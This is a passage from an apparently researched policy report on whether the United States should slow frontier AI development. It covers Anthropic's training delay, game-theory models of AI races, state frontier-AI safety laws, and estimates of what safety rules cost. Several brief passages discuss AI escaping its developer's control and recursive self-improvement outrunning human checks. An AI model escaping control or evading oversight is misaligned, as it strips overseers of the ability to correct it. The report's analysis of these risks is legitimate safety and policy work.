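Constantin also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders of its capabilities work, to safety and security. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a frontier-advancing model before letting its researchers use that model to help build the next ones. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic maintains it, because he thinks the training delay postpones dangerous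 capabilities by only days.

### Pacing by a company that is racing

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, four days before Amodei's first essay. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted by Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

Amodei's defence is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company that leads in AI can make good practices fashionable. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that competitors copy the speed as well as the good practices, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too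 low for superintelligence.

OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is the sort of imitation Amodei hopes for, but OpenAI gives up little by making it. A harder test of his strategy is whether competitors will, like Anthropic, delay a model when nothing has gone wrong.

The strategy may work less well on Chinese developers. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills within a year. Liu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on without him. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His first reason would hold even if Anthropic did not exist, but the second is a response to the kind of lead Anthropic says it wants.

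A reader argued in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) that Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after he has called it a "grave danger". Softer language would have a limited effect because Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate while the United States tries to keep it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. Amodei does want talks, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

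### The charge of self-interest

A company in front gains if everyone slows down together, because its competitors have less chance to overtake it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for pacing. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". According to a photo caption in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (2026), the shares began trading on 19 November, which was eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay.

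The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar accusation in an article that People's Daily Online reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Global Times has an obvious interest in the matter, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips.

Thompson (2026) also believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that rapid improvement in AI has created business problems for the leading companies. He calls these problems overhangs and argues that slower improvement would reduce them. On his account, a slowdown could benefit Anthropic even if nobody there had planned it for that reason.

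Amodei answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The training delay supports him. He wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and if Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. Anthropic's position on state laws and liability is also odd for a company trying to capture its regulators, which would more naturally ask for a single federal rule and immunity from lawsuits.

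The proposals that bind everyone are less reassuring about Anthropic's motives, because they would also hold back its competitors and could suit a market leader whether or not they made AI safer. They could still be good policy, but legislators have reason to be careful about letting Anthropic choose details such as which capability thresholds count. Amodei also now answers to public shareholders, many of whom will want growth, so he may find further delays harder to justify.

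### Who should set the pace

Karpf likes the general shape of Amodei's ideas but does not trust the industry to carry them out. His main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators a company invites can be a much weaker check, because the company can send them away.

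Pay is another problem. Karpf reports that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually, and if the industry's own funders match those salaries, the evaluators are no longer independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

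Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his first essay, Amodei already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in his second, published after Karpf's criticism, he asks for mandatory testing and government power to block models. Lifland expects disputes over what to block because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. A legal mandate would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators but would not by itself stop it from hiring them, so a law would also need rules on who pays evaluators and how soon they may join a company they have inspected.

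### Whether the lead is large enough to spend

Critics on both sides think the American lead is too small for Amodei's purpose. Leavy calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage" because the United States could lose the race to superintelligence. Lifland thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to get an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

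Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he also wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Even if the United States used up its entire lead, it would gain a year at most. The plan therefore works only if export controls lengthen the lead towards the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic described in May, or if China also slows down.

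It is also unclear what the lead consists of. Bauschard points out that one country can have the best frontier model while the other has better robots and uses AI in more of its factories. He thinks Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. If it would not, the United States could safely give up more of its lead than Amodei suggests. But a country that trails in manufacturing may be relying on its models to make up the difference.

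According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. That is plausible for delays of a few weeks at a time. A company can lengthen a 14-day wait if Chinese models stay well behind, and drop it if they catch up. But the evidence that they have caught up could come too late, because a Chinese company need not release its best model as soon as it has one. Americans might discover only afterwards that the delays had used up their lead.

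## The case against treating AI as a race

Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of China and use part of its lead for safety. Other critics of fast AI development don't think the lead is worth having. Some believe that an AI nobody can control would harm every country, whoever built it. Others think that talking about a race helps create one, or that no lead in AI will last long enough to matter. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

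### Uncontrolled AI as a danger to every country

Campaigners at PauseAI and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, think the main danger is losing control of AI. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, neither China nor the United States would gain by building superintelligence first.

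Few people are that pessimistic. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses simple games to work out when racing makes sense for people who are less so. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI, which means giving up one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, but if both build, both end up worse off than if neither had.

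Grace then supposes that building might destroy everything, which costs each player ten units. If the chance of destruction is 50 percent, a player can expect these average payoffs:

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player does not build | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

The −1 is the average of gaining nine units (ten taken from the rival, minus one for building) and losing eleven. Each player should now build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back.

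The same payoffs can be used with any probability of destruction, p. Building alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 45 percent. If the rival is already building, joining in has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p and holding back has a payoff of −10, so joining in is better unless p is above 90 percent.

Extinction is surely much worse than losing a contest. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the 45 percent threshold falls to about 8 percent. The 90 percent threshold stays the same, because in Grace's game the danger is the same whether one player builds or both do. Her argument is therefore a strong reason not to start a race, but a much weaker reason to leave one that a rival will continue.

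In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They call the situation a trust dilemma because, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather stop if it could be sure the other would too. They also think the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, makes the race dangerous, because it gives a country that is about to lose a reason to attack first.

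### How competition makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

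A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and both know it. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth s(1 − e). B stops trying to overtake when the two are equal, which happens at:

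s = gap in capability ÷ enmity = 0.3 ÷ e

If e is 1, A can sustain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, A can sustain 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The teams' capabilities are the same in both cases, but in the second they mind losing less.

With e at 1, doubling the gap to 0.6 also reduces the chance of disaster to 40 percent, which supports Anthropic's view that a longer American lead would make AI safer. But a policy that widens the gap can increase enmity. If export controls widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, A's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, so the model is useful for considering whether a policy raises or lowers risk, but it can't predict by how much.

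Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and, surprisingly, so does giving them information about capabilities. If enmity is 1, capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other's, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance averages 67 percent, because the leader cuts corners on safety whenever its rival is close.

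That result is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open with one another, but it depends on each team choosing only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, let two firms watch each other and respond. Both firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, and the risk depends on whichever is further ahead. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where

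proportional gain in profit from further progress = added risk of disaster

with the gain worked out as if the rival were standing still. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may race until disaster strikes. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they always do. Faster detection can even backfire at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could also be countries, such as the United States and China.

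### Whether talking about a race creates one

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, but speeches and newspaper advertisements can increase it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the psychology behind this argument. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' choices reflected their opponents' actions, a fear of falling behind and their own attitudes to risk. How people play a game is weak evidence of how governments act,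 but a politician who says the country is losing to China appeals to the same fear.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 manuscript, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the idea of the two countries racing to dominate the world through AI started out as "a fiction" and largely still is one. He thinks the real race is between mostly American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He adds that many of those who describe a race with China benefit from that story through their investments or lighter regulation.

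Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" as he sought billions of dollars from the government for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. People who worry about catastrophic risks also helped to spread the idea of a race. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much work on such risks and is Transformer's main funder, supported two of the research organisations that appear to have influenced President Biden's policy on China.

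China's official plans are less ambitious than talk of a race suggests. Its main national AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and its latest Five-Year Plan contains only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the heads of DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 two months after Transformer's article appeared. The plans are good evidence of what the government wants. But Chinese companies can get close to the frontier whether or not their government is racing, so the plans are a poor guide to how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down.

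Talk of a race can make it harder to argue for AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

That is only one anecdote, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If so, a government that races because it expects its rival to race anyway may be causing the race it fears. But rivals pay attention to the models a country builds as well as to what its leaders say, so China would probably not be much reassured if the United States softened its rhetoric but kept building just as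 fast.

### Technologies that nobody won

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubts that countries usually gain much by winning a technology race. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity, cars and computers as examples. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but every developed country ended up with electricity and cars, and Taiwan now makes the most advanced computer chips. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than the atomic bomb, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, whereas a country without the atomic bomb had nothing like it.

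Alexander's examples are a little selective. Britain industrialised long before China, and its steam-powered warships helped it win the First Opium War in the early 1840s. China got steamships too, but too late for that war. Alexander does grant that an AI lead might decide a badly timed war.

He also allows for one large exception, recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a small lead in time can become an enormous lead in ability:

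leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

With a six-month lead, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's if ability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The leader would also reach the faster rate first, which could lengthen the lead beyond six months. Electricity was different because a better power station did little to help engineers design the next one.

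Alexander doubted that AI would take off like this, because he expected a shortage of compute to hold it back. He was writing before GPT-5, and his doubts look weaker now that models do much of the work of building their successors. Compute may still limit the process, since automated researchers also need chips for their experiments.

But fast self-improvement would also be the worst time to hurry. If an AI rewrites itself many times in one night, its developers cannot check each version before it builds the next. Alexander argues that people who call AI a race are inconsistent, because they treat it as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety and as a prize worth any risk when someone suggests delay. Trump came close to this in September 2026, when he dismissed the idea of robots taking over but insisted on winning.

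A person could consistently hold a position in between. AI might give a country a large military advantage for several years and never escape anyone's control, in which case a lead would be valuable and fairly safe to pursue. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that such an advantage is unlikely to last because Chinese laboratories would probably reach superintelligence soon after American ones. On this view, the United States would keep a monopoly only if its advantage were decisive immediately. The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own.

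### The three assumptions behind deregulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues with the race's supporters on their own terms. Abiri, a law professor in China, accepts that national security matters most and asks whether dropping safety rules would improve it. He thinks the policy makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- **Durable lead.** A burst of speed opens a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
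- **Low drag.** Safety rules delay developers so much that removing the rules makes a real difference to the race.
- **Net security benefit.** Being first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri argues that a lead in AI is not durable, citing Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on the site shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. He attributes this to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

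His figures are old, and a percentage gap on a leaderboard can't be converted into months. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, partly because the best models were nearing the maximum score. His conclusion still fits Sacks's June 2026 estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead, which is not durable by most standards. But a short lead could be enough if it came just as AI began to improve itself rapidly.

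Abiri's evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries, and some of it weakens his case. He points out that the Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But even 9.9 months is longer than the entire American lead as Sacks estimates it. Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held up ERNIE Bot, Baidu's chatbot, for about six months. This shows that China does regulate AI, but also that a rule can delay a model significantly. Abiri admits that badly designed rules do harm, and his more modest claim, that a rule's design matters more than whether the rule exists, is easier to accept.

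On security, he argues that deregulation removes protection against disinformation now, biological weapons within a few years and uncontrollable AI later. He mistakenly cites a leak of the weights of Meta's Llama 3 model as an example. His sources are about earlier Llama models, and Meta published Llama 3 for anyone to download.

His claims are also in tension. If new abilities spread between countries within months, American rules for American models cannot keep a dangerous ability out of Chinese open-weight models for long. They can still delay its first appearance, which has some value. His argument is strongest for safeguards that work regardless of who built the model. For instance, a laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a would-be attacker who got help from any country's AI.

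### Jobs, power bills and the name Luddite

Many people want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction or China. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, who defended the original Luddites in his 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*, calls himself a Luddite and has urged newspaper readers to become Luddites too. He thinks companies are using AI much as factory owners used machines in the Luddites' time, to cut wages and take control of the work. The race with China has little bearing on this complaint, because an illustrator who loses work to an AI model is no better off if the model is American.

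Others want voters to have more say over how fast AI spreads. Senator Bernie Sanders first called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have since proposed a bill that would slow the growth of compute, and therefore of frontier models, without regulating any model directly.

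Local voters have gone further than Congress. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A company that loses in one town can often build in another, so the effect on the country's total compute is uncertain. That effect will grow if enough towns vote the same way.

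Some supporters of the industry blame China for this opposition. According to Transformer, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centers. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), published in China Daily, reports that Fox News apologised on air after the investor Kevin O'Leary, a regular guest, alleged that Chinese money was funding opponents in Utah. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and has an obvious interest in the subject.

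Many safety advocates hesitate to support these campaigns. Grace writes that people who appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". She quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that a push to slow research through regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace disagrees, because many AI researchers also think AI could be catastrophic and presumably don't want to destroy the world.

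There are also practical reasons for caution. A company that pays for its own power plant may satisfy neighbors who complain about electricity bills, but this doesn't make the models it trains any less dangerous. A national moratorium could push data centers into countries where American safety rules don't apply, and it would restrict compute for everyone, including hospitals and safety researchers. An alliance with Sanders could also lose safety advocates the Republican votes that a federal safety law would need.

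### What happens if only one country stops

If the United States left the race and China continued, a dangerous AI might arrive later, but it would come from developers whom American officials cannot regulate. This is a serious problem even for people who think nobody can win. In Grace's game, a player whose rival is certain to build should build too unless disaster is almost guaranteed. There may also be more than two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. However, very few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model.

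The critics' partial answer is that the US government can slow most of the race by itself, if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the main race is between American companies. A slowdown would also deprive Chinese companies of some of the new models they learn from. An American halt would therefore gain some time even if China refused to join, though nobody knows how much.

Grace adds that a country can make its rival's AI safer without beating it. In one of her models, the rival puts all its effort into speed. AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of leaving the world permanently stuck with a mediocre outcome. A player who puts everything into safety gives up a 50 percent chance of finishing first, but half of the safety benefit passes to the rival. Under these assumptions, the player should work only on safety, because making the probable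 winner safer is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely.

The result depends on the rival using the research. If Chinese developers ignored it, an American halt would give up the lead without making Chinese AI safer. Grace says her models are sensitive to such details, and she presents the models as a reason to doubt that racing is obviously right. She also points out that if the United States would accept a joint slowdown but is afraid to stop alone, China is in a good position to propose one.

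## How much safety rules slow AI development

Safety rules differ greatly in how long they delay a frontier model. A developer can publish a safety plan without postponing anything, whereas a ban on training a model postpones it by design. Tests, audits and limits on release fall somewhere in between.

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could happen if a model helped someone make a weapon, committed a serious crime with no meaningful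 human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played in them
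- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework and transparency report as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and to pay part of the cost of the office that runs the scheme. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

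Illinois became the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
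| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

### Disclosure and incident reports

None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. The developer can publish the transparency report at the same time as the model. A system card, the technical document that large developers usually publish with a new model, counts as the report if it contains the required information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

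California's legislators also wrote into the law that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. That matters for the sum, because a rule costs a company only the work it would not otherwise have done:

cost of a rule = cost of the required work − cost of the work the company would have done anyway

For Anthropic or OpenAI, the difference is probably small. It will be larger for a developer that used to publish little.

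These laws could still delay a release indirectly. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, and New York can fine it for failing to. If a company has promised in its framework not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready, it can't quietly drop the promise because a rival is about to launch. It can rewrite the framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Being held to their promises also gives companies a reason to promise less.

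### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander tried to put a price on rules like these in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, and estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He expected the training of GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. At the low end of that range, the testing would add:

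$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1 percent

People who work at AI companies told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the testing itself, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for what he thought safety advocates would ask for next, which was outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips. At the time, he put American compute at ten times China's. If safety rules use up 2 percent of it, the advantage becomes:

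10 × 0.98 = 9.8

An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one 9.8 times as large.

Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by:

(1 to 2 years) × (1 − log₁₀ 9.8) ≈ 3 to 6 days

The cost of training is the least certain number in this estimate. If a run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same testing would add 1 percent to the cost before the tenfold increase and 10 percent after it, and the advantage would fall to ninefold. That would shorten the lead by roughly two to five weeks. On the other hand, Alexander attributes the cost of all the testing to the rules, though the leading companies already do much of it.

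### Krishnan's reply

The writer Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but not his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that companies can't separate safety work so neatly from their other work. Engineers have to wait for decisions, prepare material for evaluators and rearrange their plans around them. He calls this "coordination friction" and thinks it slows the whole organisation.

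His example is Facebook's legal department. He estimates that it has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but thinks it holds the business back by far more than that. He grants that it may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also wonders whether the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance work.

Alexander answered in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that his figure already included friction. He had multiplied the cost of testing by ten because people at AI companies told him to allow for complexity and delay, so adding more for friction would count it twice. Krishnan replied that he would accept 1 to 2 percent as the extra cost, but called friction "a structural limit on velocity" rather than a tax.

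The difference is important. A tax reduces what a company can spend on each model, while a limit on speed takes a share of every month:

time lost = slowdown × time elapsed

A 2 percent slowdown delays American developers by about a week a year, and a 10 percent slowdown by about five weeks. After three years at 10 percent, they are more than three months behind where they would have been. The delay could be greater if models are used to build their successors, because each delayed model also becomes available for that work later.

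Alexander is right about the double counting, since his tenfold increase was meant to include delay. But that increase comes from informal conversations, and Krishnan has no better number. Facebook's lawyers deal with contracts, privacy, antitrust and much else, and the size of their department doesn't measure how much they slow the company down. On recruitment, one reader who knows many AI researchers pointed out that compliance work on frontier models is mostly designing and running evaluations, which researchers are generally happy to do.

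Krishnan also asked Claude to simulate 1,024 combinations of assumptions about AI, China and regulation. The result came out against regulation by 1.5 percent. Krishnan did not claim that the simulation was accurate, and Alexander asked whether it had rated a slowdown of 1 or 2 percent as bad as human extinction.

The disagreement is easier to judge when the cost is a delay:

share of the lead lost = delay ÷ lead

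A one-month delay is about 4 percent of a two-year lead. If the lead is only 6 to 12 months, as Amodei thinks, it is 8 to 17 percent. Alexander's own figures imply a delay of less than a week. Disclosure and testing rules are therefore a serious handicap only if they slow development several times as much as he assumed, or if they become much stricter.

### Audits and rules that grow

Krishnan thinks safety rules will become stricter, as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The history of the state laws partly supports this. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But nine months after SB 53 became law, Illinois enacted its own audit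 requirement, which starts two years earlier than California's would have. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a change from documenting safety practices to demonstrating that they work.

The laws will also cover more models even if nobody amends them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will still exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties.

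Complying with three state laws need not cost three times as much as complying with one, because a company can use much the same framework and reports in all three states. The laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They also formally cover foreign developers, including Chinese ones, whose models are available in those states, but a state would probably struggle to collect a fine from a company that has no American office and gives its model away.

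The Illinois audit will probably add more work for staff than delay to development. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an official version from before final passage, requires an auditor to check once a year whether the company has complied with the law. The auditor can see unredacted documents but has no power to delay a model. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

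If developers had to pass the mandatory tests that Amodei proposes before releasing a model, the delay would depend on how many qualified testers there were and how quickly they worked. A two-week test would barely delay a release if the company was going to spend those two weeks on its own checks anyway, but a queue of several months would be a real handicap.

### Limits on release

Government decisions about model releases have caused the clearest delays so far. Chinese regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, and in June 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicts that such interventions will become more frequent as models become more powerful.

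A ban on releasing a model delays its use by customers more than it delays research. The developer loses revenue that would have helped pay for the next model, but its researchers can still use the unreleased one to build that successor, unless the ban also covers internal use. Chinese companies also have to wait longer to train their own models on its outputs. A short ban may therefore reduce the American lead by less time than the ban lasts, even though it is expensive for the company.

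Rules on how ordinary organisations use AI could do the United States more harm than rules on frontier models. Alexander's main example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which in its original form required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions about people to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. A trillion-dollar company can afford a fixed cost for each model, but a small clinic may decide not to use AI at all. Alexander thinks China hopes to win by putting slightly worse models to better use in factories, schools and drones, so he worries more about rules that discourage use. The Colorado law was about discrimination, though, and the safety advocates in this debate mostly want rules for the companies that build the models.

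### Limits on training

The effect of a limit on training can be estimated from Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI development to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

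That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its researchers can spend the six weeks testing ideas and improving methods for use in the run that starts in January. They can also keep improving existing models. Amodei's description can still be fair, because customers and competitors care when a particular model comes out, even if the underlying research has barely slowed.

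Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model and slow recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project estimated how long two such rules would postpone two milestones:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

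These medians are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

Two months is between a sixth and a third of a 6-to-12-month lead, and five months could be most of it. If only American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days and China kept up its own pace, critics would have a strong case that safety rules give away the lead.

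### Evidence from Europe

Vance and other critics of regulation often use Europe as a warning, since it has stricter technology laws than the United States and much weaker AI companies. The best measurements of such laws' effects concern the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and cut the arrival of new ones by half. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that young European technology companies raised less money than their American counterparts after the law took effect.

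These large effects support Vance's complaint that the GDPR burdens small firms. But the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person app company, while state laws like SB 53 put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The GDPR studies are therefore a better guide to laws like Colorado's than to SB 53.

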